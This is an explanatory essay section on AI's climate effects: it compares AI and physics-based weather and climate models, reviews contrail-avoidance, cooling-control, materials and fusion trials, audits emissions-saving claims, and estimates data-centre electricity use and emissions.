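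*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared the ECMWF's conventional high-resolution forecast with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind from around the world. The ECMWF forecast was consistently more accurate. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*) that such models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

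The AI models in that comparison each gave a single, averaged forecast, which makes extremes look milder whether or not the model has learned about them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in October, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, that this made the comparison unfair. They compared ensembles with ensembles instead, using forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. In the table, WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, and the second row shows the ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

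| Forecast | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement over the raw ECMWF ensemble in predicting records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

During the July 2022 heatwave, all of the ECMWF's forecasts for London made three and a half days ahead were too cool. The statistical correction fixes most of these misses but predicts too many records. The AI models miss few records and predict about the right number overall.

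For heat, this answers much of the earlier criticism. Engelke and Zhang had told Physics World (2026) that they expected ensemble models to have similar trouble with extremes, and on this evidence they were wrong about heat, at least in 2022. But a "record" here means the highest temperature for a particular place, month and hour since 1979, so an unusually mild night in January can count. The models' training data often included hotter air elsewhere. A hurricane stronger than any in the training data is a much harder test, and so is a planet 2 or 3 °C warmer.

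### Ten days and fifty years

Forecasters can check a ten-day forecast every day, so they can spot a bad model within weeks. Fifty-year forecasts are harder to test because good satellite coverage of the atmosphere began in 1979, and the detailed record doesn't yet span fifty years. Errors also have far more time to build up. At six hours per step, a model takes 40 steps to forecast ten days and about 73,000 to forecast fifty years, so a bias too small to notice in a weather forecast could make a climate projection badly wrong.

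The other difficulty is that the future climate lies outside the training data. Conventional models also have this problem to some extent, since modellers tune their cloud approximations to the present climate. But their equations of motion will still hold in 2075, while the statistical patterns an AI model learns from the last few decades of weather may not.

Henn and colleagues tried to measure how serious this is in AIMIP, the first big comparison of AI climate models, which covered eight models from six groups. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, with a small exception for one, and then ran them up to 2024. The models received the real sea-surface temperatures and sea ice throughout. This makes the test easier than it may sound, because the sea covers about 70 per cent of the planet and the air just above it stays close to the water's temperature.

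Most of the models matched the average climate of the period better than GFDL-CM4 did. That is impressive, but they had trained on the dataset used to score them, and GFDL-CM4 had not. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño well. They were less reliable on warming. NeuralGCM and a few others captured the extra warmth of 2015 to 2024, but three models, including a version of ACE2, fell short.

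Henn and colleagues then tested how the models' land temperatures responded when the sea was 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics gives good reason to expect the land to warm more than the sea. The results from NeuralGCM and DLESyM, a model from the University of Washington and Nvidia, roughly matched that expectation. In two other models, the land warmed, but not more than the sea. In the remaining three, including ACE2, the land cooled.

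This may be partly because the organisers did not let the models use CO2 as an input. CO2 has risen so steadily since 1979 that a neural network can use it to identify the year. A model could then learn that a certain level of CO2 means 1997 and therefore a strong El Niño, which would improve its score on past years but be useless for predicting future ones. An earlier version of ACE2 that did use CO2 had followed the warming trend much better. Researchers must therefore either leave out the main cause of climate change or include it in a form that lets models reproduce past events by identifying the year.

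A model can also match the past climate for the wrong reasons. The upper atmosphere has cooled in recent decades, mainly because of rising CO2 and ozone loss. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* found that most of the eight models reproduced this cooling without information about either cause. They had presumably learned that a warmer sea goes with a cooler upper atmosphere, which was true in the training data but may not hold in the future. One model reproduced a regular cycle in the high-altitude winds only during the years it had trained on. NeuralGCM's results suggest that building in some physics helps, but DLESyM did well without it, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is best.

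Simple methods are surprisingly hard to beat at some parts of climate prediction. Björn Lütjens and colleagues, in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024), compared neural networks with a method that is little more than drawing straight lines:

local warming = local factor × global warming

If a town in the Arctic warms 2.5 times as much as the global average, then 2 °C of global warming means 5 °C there. Researchers tested straight-line estimates like this on ClimateBench, a standard set of climate simulations for testing emulators. The estimates were more accurate than those of ClimaX, a neural network with about 100 million adjustable numbers, on three of four quantities, including temperature and rainfall.

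The result for rainfall was surprising, because rainfall doesn't respond to warming in a straight line. It happened because ClimateBench had only three simulations for each emissions scenario, and the neural networks were partly learning the random variation in them. When Lütjens and colleagues used 50 simulations, a neural network predicted rainfall better than the straight lines did, though the straight lines were still better for temperature.

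For premise 2, this means AI's contribution to prediction is uneven. Simple arithmetic, based on conventional models, is mostly enough to estimate roughly how much a tonne of CO2 will warm the planet or a particular country. AI can help more with predicting rainfall, rare extremes and hurricanes over the next few days. It could also improve estimates of how clouds behave, which would narrow the range for warming per tonne. The Star mentions a team that concluded in 2024 that machine learning could replace the current cloud estimates in some models. That would be a real advance, but it would improve conventional models rather than replace them.

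### AI agents as climate scientists

The models above are all specialised AI. General AI has begun to do some of the scientists' own work. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research organisation Berkeley Earth, uses ChatGPT to write code and think up new kinds of graph. Google used its Gemini model to go through 5 million news articles and pick out 2.6 million reports of flash floods in 150 countries, then used the reports to train a tool that predicts flash floods. Small floods rarely appear in official records, and few people would have had the patience to collect these reports by hand. Researchers at the University of California San Diego have built Zephyrus, an agent meant to make it easier for students and scientists to ask questions about weather and climate data, according to the university's *New AI agent could transform how scientists study weather and climate*.

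The most ambitious example in a March 2026 Bloomberg article, republished in The Star, is a review of whether the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse. More than a dozen scientists, including Hausfather, worked on it with Gemini. They covered 79 papers and revised the text 104 times in a total of 46 working hours, about a tenth of the time such a review would normally take. The AI wrote 42 per cent of the final version, and the scientists kept nearly everything it contributed.

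They also reported that the AI's work needed "substantial oversight" and considerable expansion to meet scientific standards. AI has improved since then, so the share of the work that needs an expert is probably smaller now. Still, the review was a faster summary of what scientists already knew about the Atlantic, and it didn't narrow the wide range of estimates for the tipping point. Narrowing that range will take better ocean measurements and models. An AI agent could help build the models much sooner than it could supply decades of measurements.

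## How AI could cut emissions

Better forecasts from AI can sometimes reduce warming directly, if people act on them to run existing machines more cleanly. AI could also help people invent cleaner machines. The evidence for the first benefit is stronger, but the second could eventually matter far more.

### Steering planes around contrails

Water vapour from a plane's engines condenses on soot and freezes into a white line called a contrail. In dry air the ice soon disappears. In very cold air that is supersaturated with moisture, the crystals grow, and the line may spread into a thin sheet of cloud that lasts for hours. Like other high clouds, it traps heat. By day it also reflects sunlight, which can cancel or outweigh the warming, so the most harmful contrails are generally the ones that last through the night.

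A widely used 2021 estimate by David Lee and colleagues attributes more than half of aviation's warming effect to contrails, or about 2 per cent of the warming effect of all human activity, though the uncertainty is large. A small minority of flights cause most of this warming, and a plane can often avoid a moist layer by flying a little higher or lower if someone knows in advance where the layer will be.

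*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes the best test so far of whether an airline can avoid contrails in its normal operations. Google, American Airlines, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and the research group Contrails.org ran the 17-week trial from January to May 2025 on flights from the United States to Europe, which mostly cross the Atlantic at night. Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each of up to 28 routes to a treatment group, whose planners could try to avoid contrails, or a control group, which flew as usual.

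Google had trained a neural network on satellite images of past contrails. The network used the ECMWF's weather forecast to estimate how likely a plane was to leave a visible contrail at each point on its route. The system multiplied that probability by the average warming from a contrail at that place, season and time of day. Flights entered the trial only if their expected contrails would warm the planet at least as much as 10 tonnes of CO2, which left 1,232 flights in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control group.

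For the treatment flights, the planning software added a contrail charge of $50 per tonne to the usual costs of fuel and delay, then searched for the cheapest route overall. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground and shares responsibility for it with the pilots, saw the new plan next to the ordinary one and could choose either. After the trial, a program matched the contrails in satellite images to individual flights. The reductions below are adjusted for differences in the mix of aircraft between the groups.

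| Flights | Number | Share of distance with a visible contrail | Reduction compared with control (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,172 | 5.9% | – |
| Whole treatment group | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% (2.1–20.3%) |
| Dispatcher chose the avoidance plan | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% (9.7–46.0%) |
| Plane also flew it as planned | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% (47.1–75.3%) |

The 62 per cent figure probably overstates the method's effect a little. Dispatchers chose avoidance plans less often when they were busy, and bad weather, which keeps them busy, may also affect how many contrails form. When Sankar and colleagues instead compared those 112 flights with the ordinary plans for the same flights, the expected reduction was 49 per cent.

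The figure of 11.6 per cent looks high too. Only 15 per cent of the treatment flights had an avoidance plan, and those flights left about 30 per cent less contrail, which is a reduction of only 4 or 5 per cent for the whole group. The rest may well be luck, because the team assigned whole routes to each group rather than single flights, and a few weeks of unusual weather on some routes could easily make one group look better than the other.

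Avoiding contrails seems to use little extra fuel. The 112 flights burned 0.02 per cent more than the control flights, with a margin of error of more than one percentage point either way. Simulations suggest that avoiding contrails would raise fuel use across an airline's flights by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which is too small an increase for a trial of this size to detect. The satellite also misses many thin contrails. In one comparison, it detected only 42 per cent of the total contrail length visible in sharper images, though the thin ones probably cause less of the warming.

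The biggest obstacle was getting planes to fly the new routes. Dispatchers took part voluntarily, and neither they nor the crews liked changing altitude mid-flight. The software's tools for following the standard tracks across the North Atlantic didn't work with the avoidance plans. About half the plans that dispatchers chose were not flown as planned. Better software would help with some of these problems.

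Contrails last for hours rather than centuries, so avoiding them would reduce warming almost immediately. The benefit would end as soon as airlines stopped avoiding them, and CO2 from the fuel would keep accumulating in the meantime.

### Buildings, factories and power lines

Large buildings often keep cool by circulating cold water from machines called chillers. A control system sets how many chillers run and how cold the water is, and the best settings change with the weather and the number of people inside. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an AI controller from DeepMind and Google at two real sites. Compared with the existing controls, it cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

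Those results are close to the general estimate of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on energy. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the saving from better control of heating and cooling at around 10 per cent. Choosing better routes and driving more smoothly could save 5 to 10 per cent in transport. A better fuel mix can raise the efficiency of cement production by more than 2 per cent.

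AI could also help power lines carry more electricity. Operators usually limit the current in a line to what is safe on a hot, still day, although wind and cold let it carry more. Sensors and good forecasts let them run the line closer to its true limit. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, AI could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity in existing lines by 2035, which would help deliver wind and solar power.

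Savings of this size are worth having, especially where they pay for themselves. But warming stops only when CO2 emissions reach roughly zero, and even a perfectly run gas boiler emits CO2. Getting to zero takes different equipment, some of which doesn't exist yet in a form people can afford.

### From predicted crystal to working battery

Much of the missing equipment depends on finding the right material. A safer battery needs a solid that lets charged atoms through quickly. Carbon capture needs a substance that binds CO2 and then releases it without using much heat. Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology have published a large database of simulated candidates. Perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, tend to break down too soon. The IEA notes that people have made less than 0.01 per cent of the possible perovskites, so there may be a good one that nobody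 has tried.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, is the best-known attempt to speed up this search. The program generates candidate crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy, because a crystal tends to break down if its atoms could reach a lower energy by forming other materials. A slower physics calculation checks the most promising candidates, and the results are added to the network's training data. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures this way, of which about 380,000 looked stable even when compared with one another.

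The economists Stern, Romani and colleagues point out in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that GNoME's total is more than 45 times the number of such structures scientists had previously identified. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

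DeepMind stood by its results, and it had some evidence. Other laboratories had made 736 of the predicted crystals, which suggests that the predictions are often physically realistic. It doesn't show that the predictions are useful, though, and the laboratories made those crystals without GNoME's help.

A second argument was about the next step, making the materials. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days mixing and heating powders, trying to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted. Its builders reported 41 successes. Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. In the simulations, each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal. In about two thirds of the 41 cases, two elements had probably mixed at random over the same positions, forming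 a known compound.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the robots' ability to make compounds without help. A laboratory that can run dozens of recipes unattended is useful even when the products are already known. But the critics' objection matters more for premise 2, because a search for new materials is of little use if nobody can reliably tell which ones are new.

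Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went further in 2024. They used AI models and physics calculations to narrow about 32 million candidates for a battery's solid electrolyte to 18. Chemists then made one and built a small working battery with it. The material needs up to 70 per cent less lithium than comparable ones. As far as is publicly known, neither this work nor GNoME has yet led to a product on sale. A battery material also has to survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne, and only physical tests can establish that.

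Newer companies are also trying to speed up the testing. Periodic Labs, which one of GNoME's lead researchers co-founded in 2025, combines AI models with automated laboratories so that the models can learn from failed experiments, which chemists rarely publish. In geothermal energy, testing means drilling. The American company Zanskar uses AI to look for underground fields of hot water that show no signs at the surface, and in late 2025 it announced that it had found one in Nevada. A single success doesn't show how often the method fails, but drilling fewer dry holes would make geothermal power noticeably cheaper.

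### Controlling a fusion reactor

Fusion joins light atoms, as the sun does, and releases energy without emitting CO2. The most common design, a tokamak, uses magnets to hold a ring of electrically charged gas (a plasma) at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma tends to change shape, and if the plasma touches the wall, the reaction stops. Computers therefore have to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

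In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network could control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion device. The team trained it by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in the right shape and place. The network then controlled all 19 magnetic coils that shape the plasma in TCV, a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes and also maintained two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led group used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a common type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

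Private companies are trying to turn fusion research into commercial power plants. In October 2025 DeepMind began working with one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company's engineers use a DeepMind simulator to test ways of running the machine before it starts up. At the time, the company planned to start it in 2027. SPARC is meant to get more energy out of the plasma than it takes to heat it, but it won't generate electricity. The company hopes to open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

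AI has controlled plasmas in research fusion machines and is helping to prepare a larger one. Good control could save years of trial and error on an expensive device. It won't do much about fusion's other problems, such as finding wall materials that can withstand years of radiation, or making the plant cheap enough to compete with solar panels and batteries.

The IEA found that energy technologies including air conditioning, lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. At that pace, something invented in 2026 would become common in the late 2070s. If AI halved both stages, that would happen around 2051. This would be a large gain, but too late to keep warming below the 1.7 to 1.8 °C peak that UNEP still considers possible.

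### How many tonnes?

The IEA's main estimate in 2025 was that wide use of existing AI tools could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as putting this at about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions that year. The savings from individual tools come from case studies, but the number of firms and households that will use them is assumed. That assumption is generous, because it requires people to overcome many of the present obstacles, such as missing data and old equipment. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure this, and that the total effect could be marginal.

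The estimate excludes breakthroughs such as new batteries and fusion, so any emissions cuts from them would be additional. Avoiding 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 every year from 2035 to 2100 would prevent about 0.04 °C of warming, according to the formula for warming per tonne.

Stern and colleagues estimate a much larger reduction, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from just three sectors. Like UNEP's total, their estimate includes greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

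| Sector | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI does in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | Raises the output of wind and solar capacity by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Makes substitutes tastier, and in the best case as cheap, so that their market share reaches 18–50% instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Encourages shared journeys and makes electric cars cheaper and easier to charge |

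To estimate how fast people would adopt a product, Stern and colleagues scored its price, appeal and ease of access on a five-level scale. They used the history of similar products to convert each combination of scores into a market share, then assumed that AI would improve some of the scores by 2035. The history is real data, but nobody has measured how much AI will improve the taste of meat substitutes, for example. This makes a large difference to the results, because meat and dairy substitutes account for more than half of the top estimate. The IEA doesn't count food.

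The electricity figure also looks optimistic. Forecasts don't increase the wind, so the extra output would have to come from running turbines better and wasting less of the power they already produce. DeepMind's result for wind farms, which Stern and colleagues cite elsewhere in the paper, was a 20 per cent rise in the value of the electricity, not the amount. A supplier who can promise power in advance gets a better price for it. Other researchers can't easily check the calculation, since the data belong to the consultancy Systemiq and aren't public.

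To put these numbers in proportion, UNEP's best remaining path requires total greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 to be about 26 billion tonnes lower than in 2025. The IEA's figure is roughly 5 per cent of that, and Stern and colleagues' range is 12 to 21 per cent. Both could prove too low, because they consider AI much as it was in early 2025 and it has improved a great deal since. They could also be too high, because neither subtracts the emissions that AI might cause by making people richer or fossil fuels cheaper. (Both do compare the savings with emissions from data centres, and find the savings larger.)

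The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. It also estimates that AI could increase energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent by boosting economic growth, which could cancel the whole saving. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk similarly think that even a modest boost to growth could add far more warming than AI's own emissions.

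Oil companies also use AI to find oil and pump it more cheaply. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, Roberts (2026) interviewed Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft over its work for the industry, and the economist Maksym Chepeliev. They argue in a new paper that these uses outweigh AI's help to clean energy and could raise emissions by as much as 1.8 billion tonnes a year, more than the entire saving the IEA estimates. That figure is the top of a range from an economic model, so it deserves the same caution as the hopeful estimates.

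### An audit of the claims

Technology companies have made bolder claims than the IEA. For years Google repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients.

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, examined 154 claims about AI's benefits for the climate in eight documents and web pages from Google, Microsoft, the IEA and Stern's team. These texts cited published academic research for only 26 per cent of the claims, company publications for 29 per cent and nothing for 36 per cent. Some references were very weak. For example, the IEA's report supported its claim of a 5 per cent fuel saving on cruise ships by citing a website that names no human authors.

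Google wrote that its AI tool for assessing rooftops for solar panels would "help enable" partners to avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the total saved by all the solar installations the tool had assisted. Google's careful wording can still mislead, because many of those households would presumably have bought panels anyway. The tool's own contribution must therefore be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

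Joshi's study measures how well people support their claims, not whether the claims are true. Beyond Fossil Fuels, the campaign group that published it, was less careful about the difference. In the headline of *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), the group calls 74 per cent of the claims "unproven", but that figure is the share that cited no published paper. By that test, even a company's careful measurement of its own electricity bill would count as unproven. Joshi acknowledges that some of the examples include measured reductions in emissions, and he did not assess the IEA's or Stern and colleagues' global models.

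He also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, rather than general chatbots like ChatGPT. He defines traditional AI broadly, including robots that make new materials and chatbots restricted to a narrow subject. Even so, his finding matches the evidence from contrails, cooling and fusion, where each result came from a specialised system.

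Andrew Beebe, who invests in climate technology, thinks this kind of scepticism overlooks the larger benefit. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), he concedes that emissions from the data centre boom are a serious problem but argues that people who care about the climate should embrace AI anyway, citing the contrail trial as an example. Beebe has money at stake, and the trial only partly supports him. It shows that a specialised forecast can prevent contrails cheaply when planes follow it, but in 2025 about one in eleven eligible flights did.

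## AI's own electricity use and emissions

The emissions that Beebe calls a serious problem come mostly from data centres, which are buildings full of computers. They store files and run websites, and a growing share of them train and run AI models. A simple multiplication links the chips to the atmosphere:

CO2 emitted = tasks × electricity per task × overhead × CO2 per unit of electricity

Data centres use more electricity than their computers do, mostly for cooling, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. An efficient data centre uses about 10 per cent more than its computers, and an older one perhaps 50 per cent more. According to the IEA, by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large fridge could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

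A short text answer takes very little electricity. The IEA calculates that if AI answered every ordinary internet search, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and Britain uses a little over 300 TWh a year. But making a video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per request. If agents handled all those searches, using a hundred times as much electricity for each one, the total could approach 400 TWh a year, most of what the world's data centres now use.

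### From electricity to CO2

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Their use grew by 17 per cent that year, while total electricity use grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres still accounted for only about 8 per cent of the growth in world demand, because they started from a small base.

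In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its World Energy Outlook, published in November, projects about 1,000 TWh (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed, but not every pledge they have made (Evans, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, 2026). AI accounts for about three quarters of the growth. *Data centers devem elevar emissões de carbono em 70% até 2030* (Estadão) puts the increase in AI data centres' annual use at 350 TWh, more than Britain's total electricity consumption.

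To convert electricity use into CO2 emissions, the table uses an assumed 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for 2025, a little under the world average. For 2030 it applies the IEA's projection that data centres' emissions will rise by 70 per cent, which Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh | about 1,000 TWh |
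| Share of world electricity | 1.7% | about 3% |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 0.40 kg (assumed) | 0.33 kg (implied) |
| CO2 emitted | about 190 million tonnes | about 330 million tonnes |
| Share of world fossil CO2, at its 2026 level | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The 2025 result agrees with the roughly 0.5 per cent share that MIT Sloan gives for AI and data centres. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because grids are getting cleaner. Renewables and nuclear will supply half the world's electricity by 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

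If data centres emitted 330 million tonnes a year from 2030 to 2100, they would warm the world by about 0.01 °C, according to the formula for warming per tonne. That is small, though it excludes emissions from making the chips and buildings. The rise in data centres' annual emissions between 2025 and 2030, about 135 million tonnes, would still cancel nearly all of the fall in the world's fossil CO2 emissions in 2026.

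### The power stations behind the new demand

Emissions from data centres' electricity use vary widely between countries. Kitson reports that by 2030 gas will supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal nearly half in China. In the European Union, about 70 per cent will come from renewables. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant more than twice that, so moving a computing job from China to Europe could cut its emissions by well over half.

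The grid's average emissions per unit of electricity are also a poor guide to how much a new data centre adds. If the grid's wind and solar farms are already producing all they can, a gas or coal plant has to generate more to meet the extra demand, even where the average unit of electricity is fairly clean. In the longer run, the added emissions depend on which new power stations the demand leads people to build.

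Many of the data centres planned in the United States would run on gas. According to Estadão, developers had plans by August 2026 for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to data centres, close to the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity. They are unlikely to build anything close to that much soon. The same article puts the world's data centre capacity at 120 gigawatts now, with another 120 expected by 2030, so the capacity of the planned American gas plants exceeds the expected global increase in data centre capacity.

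Some developers plan to build gas plants on their own sites because a grid connection would take years, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants by 2030. Satellite images showed that builders had begun clearing land or construction at about a fifth of the American projects. Without a grid connection, developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent extra capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in an AI data centre's demand. Gas turbines are also scarce. If the plants ran at 60 per cent of capacity and emitted 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would release about 35 to 65 million tonnes a year, plus any methane that leaked from the gas supply. They could keep running long after the rush to build them ends, as coal plants from earlier decades have.

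### What the companies report

The largest technology companies set climate targets before the AI boom, but their reports for 2024 showed emissions rising. Google aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030. By the measure it uses for that target, they had risen 51 per cent by 2024, so it would have to cut them by two thirds in six years. Microsoft, which plans to remove more CO2 than it emits by 2030, was about 23 per cent above its 2020 level. Amazon, which aims for net zero by 2040, emitted 68 million tonnes, 6 per cent more than the year before. These totals cover far more than AI. Amazon's include its delivery vans, and much of the growth at Microsoft came from the steel, concrete and chips in new data centres.

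Company reports make electricity look much cleaner than the grids it comes from. Companies can calculate their emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based method gives a company credit for clean electricity it has paid for, wherever that electricity is used. For the 2023 financial year, Microsoft's emissions from electricity were about 8 million tonnes by the first method and 0.4 million by the second.

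Both figures can mislead. A solar farm in Texas does not power a data centre in Virginia at night, so the market-based figure understates the emissions the data centre causes. But if a bank financed a new solar farm only because of the company's contract, the location-based figure leaves out a real benefit. Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), a Russian summary of the IEA's November report, notes that data centres are the biggest buyers of renewable electricity, although their demand for fossil fuels is growing too.

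### Could the boom pay for cleaner grids?

Ted Nordhaus thinks those purchases could matter more than the emissions. He co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. In *Could AI Save the Planet?*, Nordhaus (2026) concedes that companies often power data centres with gas and sometimes coal, but argues that fast-growing demand for electricity has historically sped up clean technology. The United States built most of its nuclear plants in response to the grid's rapid growth after the Second World War, and growth in China, India and elsewhere helped solar, wind and batteries spread worldwide.

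AI's demand for electricity may encourage investment in low-carbon energy. A utility with flat demand has little reason to build anything, while one with rising demand has to choose what to build. Solar panels and batteries also get cheaper as factories make more of them, so early buyers who pay high prices help lower the price for later ones. The IEA reports that a data centre operator recently signed up for the largest battery project ever, by energy capacity, and that the share prices of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups now rise and fall with AI's prospects.

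But the share prices of gas turbine makers do too, and orders for their turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025. Fossil fuel use also grew in Nordhaus's historical examples. American coal power nearly tripled between 1960 and 1980, the period he treats as the golden age of nuclear energy, and China's coal power grew enormously alongside its solar industry. Growth can make clean technology cheaper while raising emissions for decades. For the boom to help the climate, cheaper clean technology would eventually have to prevent more emissions than the gas and coal plants built in the meantime produce, and nobody has shown that it will.

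### Whose savings count?

Another defence of AI's footprint is that AI could save more emissions than it adds. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes of CO2 from data centres in 2035, and estimates that existing AI tools could save four times as much that year. Crusoe, a data centre builder with a commercial interest in the question, argued in Fortune (2025) that the savings from AI-derived technology could greatly outweigh the added emissions.

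Critics reply that AI's emissions and the savings come from different uses of AI. Friedman (2026), in *Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming*, quotes a version of this objection from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In this version, climate research uses a tiny share of AI computing, and the growth in AI computing comes from chatbots, advertising and business software. Crediting the whole industry with the savings is then like justifying a new airport because one of its flights carries medical supplies.

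The AI applications that help with climate change seem to use only a small share of AI's electricity. Nobody has published the breakdown needed to test this properly, but most of the available evidence supports it. Joshi found that nearly all the climate benefits companies advertise come from what he calls traditional AI. An AI model can produce a 15-day hurricane forecast in less than a minute on one chip, and airlines could use AI to avoid forming contrails without any new gas plants.

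The airport comparison is less fair when applied to future benefits. Weather researchers use chips that exist because advertisers and office workers pay for them, and an AI model that writes business software can also write code for a climate scientist. If general AI designs a much better battery, the commercial boom will have paid for part of the invention. The boom would then deserve some credit, but that possibility does not justify subtracting current contrail savings from chatbots' current emissions.

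### Oil, gas and rebound

Oil companies' use of AI raises emissions directly. When Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced a partnership in 2019, they predicted that cloud computing and data analysis could raise output from the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much extra oil would release about 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, at about 0.43 tonnes a barrel.

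The net effect would be smaller because extra oil lowers the price a little, which makes some other producers pump less. If half of the new oil replaced theirs, emissions would rise by 4 million tonnes. Estimates for the whole industry depend heavily on this kind of assumption. Alpine and Chepeliev's upper estimate of 1.8 billion tonnes a year is more than nine times the emissions of all data centres in 2025. If the true figure were even a quarter of that, AI's use in oil and gas would matter more than its electricity use. Similar tools also help clean energy. Reason's *AI isn't just extracting more fossil fuels—it's unlocking renewable energy too* (2026) describes a geothermal project in New Mexico that used AI to reduce the equipment it needed above ground.

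Efficiency gains can also have rebound effects, in which a saving leads people to consume more. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. AI shows a similar pattern. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If both figures applied to the same mix of work, the amount of work would have grown about fifteenfold. Cheaper computing didn't cause all of that growth, since the models also became more useful, but efficiency alone hasn't reduced total electricity use.

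The larger rebound comes through the economy. If AI makes people more productive, they earn more and spend some of the extra income on flights, bigger houses and other things that use energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. At today's emissions per unit of energy, that would mean roughly 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2. Even the low end slightly exceeds the IEA's projection for data centres. The true figure may be lower, because the IEA expects the growth to come mainly in services and in rich countries, where extra income adds less to energy use. It also thinks energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

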